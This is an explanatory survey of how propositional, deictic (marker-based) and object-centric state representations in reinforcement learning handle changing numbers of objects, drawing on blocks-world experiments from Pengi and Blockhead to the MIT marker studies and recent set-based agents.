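# Object-centric versus propositional state representations in reinforcement learning: does either generalise across changing numbers of objects?

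## What the representations are and what generalising across object counts means

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many tasks involve objects that the program has to move, catch or avoid, and someone must decide how to describe those objects to it. The description can be one long list of named facts, a few facts about whatever the program is pointing at, or a set with one description per object. The choice matters a good deal when the number of objects changes after training. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned to handle a few plates and then has to fill a dishwasher.

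In reinforcement learning, a learning program, called the agent, receives a state at each step, which is a description of its surroundings. It takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. A value function gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Many methods estimate this function and derive the policy from it. As van Otterlo points out in *Relational Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, most interesting problems have too many states for an agent to visit each one often enough, so it has to apply experience from states it has met to states it has not. The state description determines which states look alike, and so which experience carries over.

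### One scene in three descriptions

The standard test bed is the blocks world, a table with coloured blocks that an agent can pick up and stack, one at a time. *Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002) explains the possible representations using a version in which each block has one of three colours and rests on another block or on the table. For example, a scene might have a red block on top of a green one and a blue block beside them, and the task might be to pick up the green block.

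A propositional representation gives every block an arbitrary name and lists, in a fixed order, every property each named block could have and every relation that could hold between named blocks. For example, a scene might contain a red block called block1, a green one called block2 and a blue one called block3. Three possible colours for each block make nine entries. Each block can rest on either of the other two or on the table, which makes nine more, so the agent receives eighteen zeros and ones. If block1 is on block2, and block2 and block3 are on the table, six entries are ones, three for colour and three for position. Van Otterlo notes three drawbacks of this format. The designer has to fix the number of objects, put them in some order, and include every possible relation whether or not it ever holds, so the list soon grows long. The names are also a problem, because swapping the labels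 block1 and block3 turns the same scene into a different list.

A deictic representation describes objects by their role for the agent, such as "the block I am looking at". The agent has one or more markers, which are pointers it can place on objects, and it perceives the properties of marked objects only. With a single marker on the green block, it learns that the block it is looking at is green and not in its hand, but learns nothing about the red or blue blocks. If it then moves the marker up to a red block, it observes the same thing as it would if the red block were on the blue one. It should pick up the red block if that block is on the green one, but keep searching if it is on the blue one. This is partial observability, the condition in which different states of the world look the same to the agent. Memory can help, since an agent that remembers it has just looked up from a green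 block knows which block the red one is on. More markers also help, though Finney and colleagues observe that an agent with one marker for every object in effect has the whole propositional description again.

An object-centric representation now usually means a set of vectors, one for each object. The scene becomes (red, column 1, level 1 above the bottom), (green, column 1, bottom) and (blue, column 2, bottom), perhaps with the relation "the first rests on the second" attached. A network usually processes every vector with the same weights, and a fourth block adds a fourth vector of the same length. If the network is also permutation invariant, reordering the vectors leaves its output unchanged. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this property by shuffling the order of the objects fed to trained Atari players.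 Agents that received the objects as one concatenated list lost 85 to 93 per cent of their performance. Agents built on a transformer, which treats its input as a set unless position information is added, lost almost none.

Relations make a further step possible. A relational representation states facts and rules with variables in place of names, so that one rule covers any object that fits it. Finney and colleagues give this one for the green-block task:

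if ∃x [ colour(x, green) ∧ ∀y ¬on(y, x) ], then pick up x

Under this rule, the agent picks up a green block if nothing is on it. In the scene above, the rule does not apply until the red block is gone. After that, it applies however many blocks are on the table. A propositional learner would need a separate version of the rule for block1, block2 and so on, each checking every other block by name.

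### Where the pointers came from

Deictic representation entered AI with *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987), a program that plays the video game Pengo and showed complex, apparently planned behaviour without an explicit model of its world. In the game, bees try to sting a penguin, which can kick ice cubes at them; a kicked cube kills whatever it hits. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) explains the representation at length. Pengi has a role, the-bee-I-am-attacking, and treats whichever bee fills it the same way, whereas a conventional program would call the bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and keep a record of each. Pengi needs no inference to generalise from one bee to the next, because it does not represent them as different.

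Pengi's mechanism for pointing came from vision research. In the early 1980s, Shimon Ullman proposed that people perceive spatial relations by running visual routines, which are sequences of basic operations such as shifting the focus of processing, tracing a boundary and marking a location. Pengi uses routines of this kind. To predict where a kicked ice cube will stop, it starts from the marker on the moving cube, scans in the direction of travel and places a second marker on the first object it reaches.

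Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, then applied the same architecture to the blocks world, with many more objects. The program, Blockhead, copies a stack of lettered blocks using five markers and a circuit of 152 logic gates. Chapman demonstrates it with 45 blocks, which allow 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements. When the block it needs lies under others, Blockhead keeps one marker on that block, moves another to the top of the pile and puts the top block on the table, repeating this until the two markers coincide. Additional blocks in the way make the job longer but do not change the procedure.

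Blockhead (1989) shows that a few markers are enough to express a policy that works at almost any object count. But Chapman wrote Blockhead by hand, in a day, and he and Agre also wrote Pengi's routines by hand, so Blockhead is no evidence that an agent could learn such a policy from reward. When Finney's group at MIT had agents try to learn with markers in 2002, the markers made learning worse.

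### What each kind of object-centric description leaves out

Object-centric representations include pointers, relational features and learned slots, and these leave out different information. Pointers leave out every unmarked object. Chapman calls the unmarked parts of the image "effectively invisible", which is an advantage when they are irrelevant but a serious handicap when they matter.

Relational features can also remove absolute position. Derstroff and colleagues describe each object by its position and velocity relative to one chosen object, the anchor. With the green block as anchor, the red block is one step up and the blue block is one step to the right, wherever the blocks are on the table, so the agent does not have to relearn the same response in each place. But it cannot tell that the blocks are at the table's edge unless the set of objects includes the edge or another fixed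 landmark.

In learning from images, a slot is one of a fixed number of vectors into which a vision model divides an image, ideally one per object. The information lost is harder to specify in advance, because it depends on what the model failed to separate or encode, and the fixed number of slots limits how many objects can have their own. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), who use a related format called particles in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, explain why the ideal is hard to reach. Movement shows that a robot arm is one thing with several joints and that the cubes near it are separate things, but a model that learns from single images has little evidence of movement. Many experiments avoid the problem by using known object states, which are true positions and properties from the simulator or a tracking system. Success with known states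 is therefore weak evidence about slots, and if an experiment with markers fails, that is weak evidence about either.

### Five claims that run together

Count generalisation means that a learned policy succeeds at object counts it was not trained on. People use this term, or a similar one, for at least five claims, and each needs its own test.

The least demanding requirement is that the policy is defined at the new count, meaning that it can take in a larger scene and output an action. This can be checked by inspecting the network, without any training. A propositional list fails this requirement. In one of the experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, the list-based agent had places for nine objects and could not run with a tenth. The output can also be an obstacle, since the propositional agent at MIT needed a separate pick-up action for each named block. Set-based networks easily meet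 the requirement, but Derstroff and colleagues warn that accepting a set of unseen size is not the same as performing well on it.

Another claim is that learning is no slower when the world contains distractors, which are objects the agent need not handle to complete the task. In the scene above, the blue block is a distractor, but the red block is not, because the agent has to remove it first even though the goal does not mention it. To test this claim, an experimenter trains a fresh agent in each world and compares the learning curves. Finney, Gardiol, Kaelbling and Oates (2002) did this with one added block in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, a shorter account of the MIT experiments. They had expected the extra block to favour the marker agents, because the size of a marker agent's observation depends on the number of markers, not the number of blocks. Even if the marker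 agents had done better, the comparison would not have shown whether a policy learned in the smaller world works in the larger one, because they never tested a policy from one world in the other.

A fixed policy may also succeed zero-shot, without further training, when more distractors (irrelevant objects) are added. Stable performance is informative here only if the policy does well under the training conditions. Derstroff and colleagues ran this test in Tag, a simple game where the agent must catch one moving target among others of a different colour. They trained with five distractors and tested with none, one, five and ten. Their agent with relative coordinates caught the target equally often in every case, while the performance of the same network with absolute coordinates declined slightly. That slight decline is hard to interpret because the second agent managed only 1.8 catches per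 episode under the training conditions, against 22.4 for the first, so its score could not fall much further.

Adding objects that the agent must handle is much harder. Ten extra blocks without goals don't change the necessary moves if they stay out of the way, but ten with goals add moves, may force a particular order, and give the agent ten more things to knock over. The test again requires a frozen policy, but each new object now has its own goal, and the results should include the training counts for comparison. Haramati and colleagues trained an agent to push three cubes to their goals and then ran it with one to six. They formally define a class of value functions as generalising if, after training on M objects, the error on M + k objects grows at most linearly in k. This limit on the error does not guarantee that the agent finishes the task, since even a small error can give the wrong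 action the highest estimated value.

The fifth claim concerns a model of the world's dynamics, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Such a model might generalise to new object counts even if the policy does not. This is plausible for blocks because lifting an uncovered block has the same effect in a scene of three or thirty, whereas the right block to lift depends on everything else on the table. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which introduces an agent that learns a world model over slots, argues more generally that models split into objects and interactions predict dynamics more accurately and generalise better than undivided ones. To test the claim for object counts, one would measure the model's prediction error at the new count and then let a planner choose actions with it. Any success would be due to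 the model and the planner, because the planner works out its behaviour afresh at test time. The results of such tests also depend on the task. Mattes and colleagues report that the count test of FIOC-WM, a 2025 system with a world model learned from pixels, went from three to eight objects and covered pushing and toggling but not stacking or other precise placement.

### Counting objects and counting finished tasks

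Whole-task success is the share of episodes in which every object reaches its goal. An alternative measure, the share of objects that reach their goals, is always at least as high. On a task with three cubes whose goals lie side by side, the image-based agent of Haramati and colleagues brought 88.3 per cent of the cubes to their goals but completed only 71.0 per cent of the episodes. This is about what we would expect if each cube succeeded independently, since 0.883³ is roughly 0.69. The gap widens quickly as the number of objects grows. An agent that places each object independently with probability 0.95 finishes 86 per cent of three-object tasks but only 21 per cent of thirty-object tasks.

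A fall in whole-task success does not by itself show that the agent has become worse at handling each object, so it helps to have the per-object figure too. In the largest stacking test by Mattes and colleagues, with thirty cubes, an average of 26.8 were in place at the best moment of an episode, and whole-task success was 0.48. If errors at that rate had been independent, whole-task success would have been near 0.03. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in some episodes, with many episodes completed and the rest falling several cubes short. An average over objects does not show this, nor does it show whether an agent places all the easy objects and then gets stuck on the last one every time.

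Even whole-task success is defined differently across papers. Haramati and colleagues count a cube as done when it is within a threshold distance of its goal. Mattes and colleagues also require it to rest on its intended support, but they end the episode as soon as every cube qualifies, so the last one may still be in the gripper. Success also depends on the time limit. Mattes and colleagues allow 20 seconds per cube, and when they allowed 60, success with thirty cubes rose from 0.48 to 0.67 with the same policy.

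## How the propositional description grows with the number of objects

A propositional description of three coloured blocks has eighteen entries. With thirty blocks it has 990. Each entry is an attribute, a single fact that is either true or false, and the number of attributes depends on how many objects each kind of fact mentions. "Is red" mentions one object, so n blocks need n such attributes, and three colours need 3n. "Is on" mentions two. Each of the n blocks can rest on any of the n − 1 others or on the table, which makes n possibilities per block and n² in all. The total is

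3n + n²

or 40 attributes for five blocks, 54 for six and 990 for thirty. In general, a relation with k places, meaning one that holds between k objects, needs about n^k attributes, one for every way of filling the places with names. A three-place relation such as "x is between y and z" would add 27,000 attributes at thirty blocks.

This growth is polynomial, and it is fairly harmless when the list records only colours and "on", since thirty blocks need 990 inputs and a neural network of that input size is small. The number of possible states grows much faster. Each attribute can be zero or one, so the format allows 2^(3n + n²) different lists, about 10¹² for five blocks and 10²⁹⁸ for thirty. Most of these describe impossible scenes, such as one with a block that is both red and green, but there are still 3^n possible colourings, which is exponential in n.

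The published accounts of the MIT experiments disagree about how fast the propositional description grows. In the conference paper, Finney and colleagues write that the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of objects. In the technical report, they write that the description grows with at least the square of that number. The technical report is right about the bits, while the number of possible states grows exponentially. Finney (2003), in *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, writes that the list the agent receives grows slowly, while a table with a value for every possible list grows exponentially. Finney calls the growth of the list linear because he counts "what block1 rests on" as one field with many possible values. The neural network, however, had a separate input for each possible value, so the number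 of inputs grows with the square of the number of objects.

### Counts for five and six blocks

The MIT group worked out the numbers for its own two test worlds. The smaller has five blocks, of which three are immovable and form the table, one is green and one is red. The larger has a blue block as well. The movable blocks can stand in the three columns in 12 ways in the smaller world and 60 in the larger. To get the number of states for the propositional agent, Finney and colleagues multiply by the number of ways to name the blocks, and then by four for two yes-or-no facts (whether the hand is full, and a bookkeeping bit that marks whether the agent is active):

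12 × 5! × 4 = 5,760 and 60 × 6! × 4 = 172,800

For an agent with two markers, block names drop out and the positions of the markers take their place:

12 × 5² × 4 = 1,200 and 60 × 6² × 4 = 8,640

Adding one more block therefore multiplies the number of named states by 30 and the number of marker states by 7.2. The new arrangements contribute a factor of 5 to both figures, and the remaining factor is 6 for the names and 1.44 for the markers.

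| | Five blocks | Six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| States, named blocks | 5,760 | 172,800 |
| States, two markers | 1,200 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, named blocks | roughly 10 billion | roughly 3 trillion |
| Possible observations, details of one marked block | 512 | 512 |
| Possible observations, details of both marked blocks | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Finney and colleagues note that their figures, in the billions and trillions, count the rows of a look-up table, including combinations that never arise. For each block, the propositional agent observes one of four colours (the table counts as a colour), one of n + 1 answers to what is underneath, and one of three columns. Multiplying these out across the blocks, with the two yes-or-no facts, gives 7.7 billion and 1.4 trillion, somewhat less than the published figures. By either count, there are more than a million possible observations for every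 state that can occur. Nobody would build the full look-up table, so the thirtyfold increase in states that can occur is a better guide to how much harder the problem became.

The constant 512 also makes the markers look better than they are. With five blocks, an average of at least two states share each observation. With six blocks, the average is at least 17, because the number of states has grown and the number of observations has not. The extra block therefore still enlarges the marker agent's problem, by making it more partially observable.

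### The same scene under many names

If the six blocks in the larger world had no names, its 172,800 states would shrink to 240, because there are 6! = 720 ways to assign six names. With thirty blocks, names would multiply the number of states by 30!, or about 10³². Swapping the names changes only which name the agent has to use when it picks up a block, not what it should otherwise do.

*Exchangeable Input Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Mern, Sadigh and Kochenderfer, 2020) derives the same factor for any objects that can swap places in the list without changing the best action. If each of m objects is in a different one of v conditions, an ordered list can take v!/(v − m)! values and an unordered set v!/(m!(v − m)!), so the list has m! times as many. The saving applies only within a class of interchangeable objects, so for ten nuts and ten bolts the factor is 10! × 10!, much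 less than 20!. Blocks with individual goals are interchangeable only if each goal moves with its block's description.

A network trained on some of the m! orderings of the objects may do reasonably well on the others, so m! does not measure how much extra training an agent needs.

In a simple foraging task, Mern and colleagues found that an agent with a fixed-order list failed to learn in the time allowed when there were more than two food items, while an agent with an order-invariant input learned with five.

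### One rule, written out for every name

The rule for the green-block task has two variables: pick up x if x is green and no y is on x. A propositional version has to replace "some x" with a line for each block, and "no y" with a check on each of the others. For three blocks it reads:

- if green(1) and not on(2,1) and not on(3,1), pick up block1
- if green(2) and not on(1,2) and not on(3,2), pick up block2
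- if green(3) and not on(1,3) and not on(2,3), pick up block3

Each of the n lines has n checks, so the rule needs n² checks, which is nine for three blocks and 900 for thirty. A fourth block adds a new line and a check to every older line. An agent that has only the three lines above can therefore fail even when the green block is block1. If block4 is on top of block1, the first line still applies, and the agent tries to pick up a covered block.

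The rule for uncovering a green block is longer because its action depends on a pair of blocks. If x is on y, y is green and nothing is on x, the rule is to pick up x. This needs one line for every ordered pair, and each line has n + 1 checks, so the total is n³ − n checks, which is 24 for three blocks and 26,970 for thirty. Finney and colleagues call the block-by-block policy "tedious", although it finishes their task in four actions, compared with nine for the best marker policy.

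A neural network does not have to store these lines separately, and some of its hidden units may serve several of them. But "block1 is green" and "block2 is green" feed into separate weights, and nothing in the format links them, so the agent needs experience of green blocks under each name. Finney gives the example of an agent that has learned to take a red block off a stack. If the next block down is green, the agent has to learn to remove it from scratch.

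### Adding a block to a trained policy

A policy network trained with five blocks is undefined for six. It has weights for 40 inputs, but a scene with six blocks has 54. Of the 14 new attributes, three give the colour of block6 and eleven record what it rests on and what rests on it. If the first layer has 100 units, 1,400 weights are missing, and training with five blocks provides no way to choose them. The network also has no output for "pick up block6".

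The usual response is to retrain. In *Vejde*, Nyberg and Johnson (2025) compared agents based on graph networks with conventional fully connected ones on eight families of decision problems, and had to train a separate conventional network for each problem instance. Map-like inputs can have the same limitation. In the grid world of *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), each agent receives one map layer for every agent, plus one for obstacles and one for objects, so enlarging the team adds layers and requires complete retraining.

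A map on which all objects share the same layers avoids this growth, because its size depends on the area covered and not on the number of objects. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, tried such a map for a simulated car at a junction. Its squares were two metres wide, which limited its precision, but smaller squares would have made the input larger.

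### Empty places, shuffled names and one action per object

Mattes and colleagues describe a change in object count as a covariate shift, meaning that the policy receives different states while the dynamics stay the same, but one that also changes the state's dimension. Fixes to the propositional list mostly address the change in dimension and leave the covariate shift in place.

The most common fix is padding, in which the designer chooses a maximum number of objects and fills unused places with zeros or another fixed value. Leurent and Mercat, for example, allowed for 14 other vehicles in the conventional network they compared with their own method. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* that when there are too few vehicles, the designer adds imaginary ones too far away to affect the decision. When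 there are too many, the designer has to leave out some real vehicles, and the agent loses information about them. Dropping the most distant cars is often reasonable on a road, but in the blocks world the omitted block might be the one on top of the green block.

A zero can also be ambiguous, because it is a real position when positions are relative to the agent. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, make this objection about teams of drones, where a fixed filler value does not mark a drone as absent. Leurent and Mercat added a "presence" entry to each vehicle's description to deal with this. Coloured blocks don't need one, because every real block has a colour, so three zeros can only mean an empty place.

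Marking empty places correctly does not train the weights attached to them. In ordinary gradient training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. If the sixth place is always zero during training, its weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. When a sixth block appears, the network either responds to it at random or ignores it. A filler other than zero does change the weights, but only fits them to a constant. Lamenza and colleagues avoid the problem by combining masks, which exclude absent drones from the calculation, with a network that applies the same weights to every drone. Sharing weights in this way makes the network object-centric, and the padding is just a convenient way to store the data.

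Shuffling the names during training addresses a different weakness. Finney and colleagues reassigned the names at random each time the agent picked up the green block, so that it could not rely on a particular name. But ten objects already have 3.6 million possible orderings. Leurent and Mercat argue that a network should have order invariance built in, instead of approximating it by covering the permutations. Shuffling five names among five places also gives the agent no training with a sixth place filled.

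One could combine the two repairs and scatter five blocks at random over thirty places. Every place would then get some training. But both places in any given pair would be occupied in only 2.3 per cent of scenes, so the attributes for "on" would get very little training, and no training scene would contain more than five blocks. The network would have weights for a scene with thirty blocks, but it would not have learned how to combine the inputs from that many.

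Sorting the objects by a fixed rule, such as distance, removes the need to learn every ordering, but Duan and colleagues show that it introduces jumps in the state description. Take two vehicles described by the pairs (j, 2) and (1, 5), sorted by their first number. As j rises past 1, the list changes from about (1, 2, 1, 5) to about (1, 5, 1, 2), although the vehicles have hardly moved. The policy may then change its action abruptly too. Sorting also makes added objects more disruptive, because a new object near the top of the order shifts all the later ones to different places in the list.

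Padding also causes problems for actions. The propositional agent at MIT has a separate pick-up action for each block, so it has five actions in the smaller world and six in the larger. A designer could include spare actions from the start, but trying "pick up block6" when there is no block6 always fails, so the agent will learn to avoid an action it later needs. If the designer blocks the spare actions during training, the agent learns nothing about them. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes computing each action's value from a description of that action, so that a new action does not need its own output. For blocks, this would mean scoring "pick up" from each block's description, which gives up the propositional format for actions and still leaves the input list fixed.

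### Why planners can use propositional encodings

Planning programs have used propositional encodings for decades, and most still do. They can do this because a planner starts with a model of its actions. Drexler, Joergensen and Seipp (2026), in *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation*, define a planning task in two parts. The domain contains the relations and the action rules, written with variables, and the problem-specific part contains the objects, starting state and goal. Most planners then ground the task, which means replacing the variables with every suitable combination of objects.

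If someone adds a sixth block, the planner grounds the same rules again, obtains a longer list of propositions and searches for a new plan. It does not need the five-block list. Arbitrary block names are not much of a problem either, because the plan only has to work for one naming. A model-free reinforcement learner has no rules to ground again, and it stores what it has learned about five blocks in weights tied to particular block names.

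One long-standing method turns the task into a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a plan of at most a given length exists. A general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. Filipe and Behnke (2026), in *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, trace this method to Kautz and Selman in 1992. Finney and colleagues cite its success in planning as a reason to try propositional descriptions in reinforcement learning.

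The size of the encoding is a practical problem for planners. Filipe and Behnke warn that grounding makes it grow exponentially, with the number of places in a relation or action as the exponent. Actions usually have more places than facts. In a delivery problem, "vehicle v is at location l" has two, while "drive v from l to m" has three, so ten vehicles and a hundred locations produce 1,000 such facts and 100,000 driving actions. Filipe and Behnke therefore keep the variables in the actions and ground only part of the state description. Their encodings beat the previous best method of this type in five of nine test domains. Other planners work with variables throughout. This saves memory but is typically slower because the planner has to keep filling in the variables during the search, as Drexler and colleagues explain.

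## The early blocks-world experiments with markers

Blockhead's marker routines worked because Chapman wrote them by hand. An agent that learns such routines from reward must find out where to look as well as what to do, and it cannot tell whether an action was good until it looks in the right place. Between 1991 and 2003, researchers at Rochester and MIT studied this problem with one task, picking up the only green block in a pile after removing whatever is on top of it.

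### Avoiding ambiguous views

In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) gave their agent two markers. The action marker selects the block to grasp or the place to put one down, and the attention marker is used only to gather information. Either marker can jump to a colour, to the top or bottom of a stack, or to the table. For each marked block, the agent perceives the colour, the number of blocks stacked above it and a few other facts. The whole observation is 20 bits, and the agent has 14 actions.

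A small example shows why ambiguous observations destabilise value learning. Seven states, numbered 0 to 6, stand in a row, and the goal at the right-hand end is worth 5,000 points. Each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.8, so state 2 is worth 2,048 and state 5 is worth 4,000. The best policy is to keep moving right. But if states 2 and 5 look the same, the agent learns one value for both. If it visits them equally often, one-step learning settles at about 2,690 for the pair and only about 2,150 for state 4. In state 3, stepping back to state 2 now looks better than stepping forward to state 4, so the agent turns back. It then rarely reaches state 5, so the shared value falls until moving forward looks better again, and the policy keeps switching between the two without settling.

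Whitehead and Ballard's remedy, the lion algorithm, teaches the agent to ignore ambiguous views. After each physical action, the agent moves its attention marker four times, which gives it up to five views of the same scene. It acts on the view with the highest predicted reward (the "lion"). If the outcome falls short of the prediction, the agent resets that prediction to zero. This works in a deterministic world because a prediction from an ambiguous view averages over better and worse situations, so it is eventually too high. Predictions from unambiguous views eventually stop being too high, and the agent learns to rely on them. In the green-block task, this means keeping the attention marker on the green block, where the agent can tell how many blocks it still has to remove.

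In each run, the agent worked on 1,000 random piles of four blocks, with a limit of 30 physical actions on each. Averaged over 200 runs, it settled at just under 12 actions per pile, which Whitehead and Ballard put at about 125 per cent of the optimum. By the end it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of piles, though it still failed on about 10 per cent of those with three blocks on top of the green one.

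Whitehead and Ballard then added between 0 and 20 outlying blocks to each pile. The agent took slightly longer and succeeded slightly less often, but it still learned a workable policy. This is good evidence that an agent can learn with markers despite distractors, but not evidence about new object counts, because the number of blocks varied throughout learning and they held no count back for testing. The choice of inputs also explains much of the agent's success, since the number of blocks above the green one does not depend on how many lie elsewhere. That input had only two bits, so the agent could not distinguish having to remove three blocks from having to remove more.

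The lion algorithm needs at least one unambiguous view of every situation, and Whitehead and Ballard concede that many tasks don't provide one. Their example is the copying task that Chapman's program solved. Even with extra markers, their agent could not learn to spell "fruitcake" in blocks, because it could check only four letters at a time with four markers. A learner that has to recognise success from its current observation must see the whole word at once, which Chapman's program did not need to do. The algorithm is also unreliable outside deterministic worlds. If a stack tips over once, the agent may discard a correct prediction, and then the predictions for the steps that lead up to it.

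An agent can also use memory instead of avoidance. McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, introduced an algorithm that stores recent experience in a tree and creates only as much memory as the task needs. Using this short history, McCallum's agent could do the green-block task with a single marker. Finney and colleagues explain in their technical report that the agent also took, with some probability, the action a teacher would have taken. The teacher guided only exploration, but McCallum found that this greatly improved learning.

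### Three agents at MIT

Whitehead, Ballard and McCallum had designed algorithms to suit markers. Finney and colleagues kept to fairly standard algorithms and varied the state description, so that they could compare markers with a full propositional list. They provided no teacher, and they chose inputs and actions that seemed reasonable for any task with blocks. Their marker agents therefore had no input for the height of a stack and no action for jumping to its top, and had to build such searches out of single steps.

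The group tested two marker agents. Each has a marker called the focus, which it uses for looking and acting, and a second marker that can save a location for later.

| Agent | What it perceives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Focused markers | Colour of the focused block, whether it is in the hand, and whether the second marker is next to it | 12 marker actions |
| Wide markers | The same kind of information for both marked blocks | The same 12 actions |
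| Propositional | Colour, column and supporting block for every named block | Lift a named block, put down, move the hand left or right |

All three also perceive whether the hand is full. Four of the 12 marker actions move the focus up, down, left or right, and another four send it to a red, green, blue or table-coloured block. The remaining four pick up the focused block, put a block down on the focused stack, bring the second marker to the focus, and send the focus to the second marker. Picking up works only if the focused block is movable and has nothing on it.

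In the five-block world, a red block covers the green one. The six-block world adds a blue block beside them as a distractor. Finney and colleagues expected the blue block to narrow any lead the propositional agent had, and thought the learning curves would cross with enough blocks.

The experiments used two learning methods. In the first, a small neural network for each action estimates the total reward that follows from taking it. The input is the current observation and, for the marker agents, some preceding observations and actions. The networks learn by SARSA, a rule that moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next action the agent actually takes. The second method, the G algorithm, grows a decision tree that at first treats all situations alike. It splits a group of situations only when a statistical test shows that some fact about the present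 or recent past makes a difference to reward. The researchers hoped that this would let the agent pick out the few useful facts in its history.

### Rewards and scores

The agent received 5 points for lifting the green block, lost 0.2 for an action that failed, such as trying to lift part of the table, and lost 0.1 for any other action. One action in ten was random. After every 200 learning steps, the experimenters paused learning and added up the agent's reward over 100 test steps, still with one random action in ten. Whenever the agent lifted the green block, they restored the starting arrangement and reassigned the names or markers at random. They averaged the results of ten runs in the five-block world and five in the six-block world.

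Each agent's score ran from 0, for the worst possible action at every step, to 1, for the best policy available with its own representation. The propositional agent needs four actions to finish the task, so its best policy lifts the green block 25 times in 100 steps. The best sequence for the marker agents takes nine actions according to the conference paper, which allows 11 lifts, but six according to the technical report, which allows 16. A marker agent with a score of 1 would therefore complete far fewer tasks than a propositional agent with the same score. Because the scale favours markers in this way, their poor results are stronger evidence against them.

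Low scores also require careful interpretation. With these rewards, an agent that avoided every failed action but never lifted the green block would lose 10 points in a test where the worst agent loses 20. It would score about 0.07 on the propositional scale and between 0.11 and 0.15 on the marker scale, depending on which best sequence set the maximum.

Finney's master's thesis describes a six-action sequence: look at the red block, pick it up, look to the side, put it down, look at the green block and pick that up. The sequence is short because the agent assumes that the red block is on the green one, and later that it is not. If a random action interrupts the sequence or someone puts the red block back, the sequence fails. A safer policy starts at the green block and looks up each time to check whether anything is there. Finney counts this policy as two steps longer but prefers it because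 an agent can start it from any situation.

### What happened when the blue block arrived

With neural networks, the propositional agent learned best in the five-block world. It still learned better than the marker agents after the blue block was added. The marker agents did worse than before, although their observations were no larger and the task had not changed.

Even with the G algorithm, the marker agents never learned the task as well as the propositional agent had with neural networks. The propositional agent made no progress with the G algorithm at all. According to the conference paper, the marker agents learned faster with the G algorithm's trees than with networks, at least until the trees reached the size limit, but according to the technical report, tree learning was slower once the blue block was present. In both accounts, neither method gave the marker agents an advantage over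 the best propositional agent.

Finney's thesis reports similar experiments with a reward of 2 for the green block and without random actions during tests, so random test actions cannot have made good marker policies look bad. In longer runs in the five-block world, every marker agent found a good policy at some point but did not keep it. The propositional agents appeared to reach the best policy and keep it.

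In the thesis, Finney also tested how much history the marker agents needed. One past step is enough to express a good policy for this task, but in the six-block world the agents had no success with one step and made some progress with three. Finney had expected extra history to hurt, since it adds many irrelevant inputs. Finney's explanation is that early in learning an agent rarely takes two useful actions in a row. A longer window still contains the first useful action when the second comes several steps later, so the agent can learn that the two belong together and then drop the steps between them.

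### How exploration loses the focus

The group first suspected that exploration was the problem. A propositional agent that tries a random action can usually carry on afterwards, because "pick up block2" means the same thing at every step. For a marker agent, the result of "pick up" depends on where the focus is, and a random action often moves the focus.

The technical report works through the probabilities. Suppose the hand is empty and the focus is on the red block, so that picking it up is the right move. A random marker agent has one chance in 12 of doing this. The chance that it sends the focus somewhere less useful is about 48 per cent, nearly six times as high. At the same point, a random propositional agent has one chance in eight of lifting the red block, and none of its other actions sets it back. (The eight actions include attempts to lift the three table blocks.)

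Finney and colleagues measured how this difficulty grows by letting agents act at random and counting the steps until one lifted the green block. They added up to a dozen blue blocks on either side of the original stack and averaged 10,000 trials for each arrangement. The average number of steps rose far more steeply for the marker agent than for the propositional agent. The marker agent's observation stays the same size, but each extra block is another place the focus can end up, and the agent can't directly perceive where it is.

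They then tested three possible causes:

- The marker agent needs a longer sequence of actions. They gave the propositional agent a seven-action version of the task, with two red blocks on the green one. Its search time grew somewhat faster than before, but nowhere near as fast as the marker agent's.
- The marker agent has more actions to choose from. They removed the two actions that move one marker to the other, which left ten. This made very little difference.
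- Picking up depends on the exact position of the focus. They changed the action so that it lifts the top block of whichever stack the focus is in. Search time then grew at about the same rate as for the propositional agent.

The changed pick-up action also fixed most of the learning problem. With neural networks, the marker agents learned about as fast as the propositional agent in the five-block world and slightly faster in the six-block world. This is the only result in the study that favours markers, and it suggests that the original failure was due more to the actions than to the size or content of the observations.

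The new action allows a simple policy that needs no memory. The agent looks at the green block and picks up the top of that stack. If its hand is then full, it looks at the table and puts the block down there. Then it looks at the green block again. It never has to find the top of the stack or know whether the block in its hand was the red one. The policy can fail because "look at the table" selects a table block at random. This may be the one under the green block, in which case the red block goes straight back on top. But the agent can try again, whereas with the original actions a misplaced focus could spoil the whole sequence.

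Neither kind of agent learned the optimal policy even in these later tests. The propositional agent still had to learn what to do under every assignment of names, and the best marker policy still depended on history. The repair also relies on an action that clears the top of a stack, which suits a task about uncovering blocks but would be less useful if the agent had to choose a particular block by looking at it. Finney and colleagues found it "unsatisfying" that they had to remove the dependence on the focus, since control over attention had made markers attractive to them.

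### Trees that kept growing

The trees failed for other reasons. The propositional agent needs a very large tree because it has to identify the red and green blocks under every possible naming. By Finney's count, just choosing which block to pick up when the hand is empty takes 113 leaves, and the algorithm has to keep statistics on 6,667 candidate splits beneath them. The largest practical tree in the thesis experiments had 3,000 nodes.

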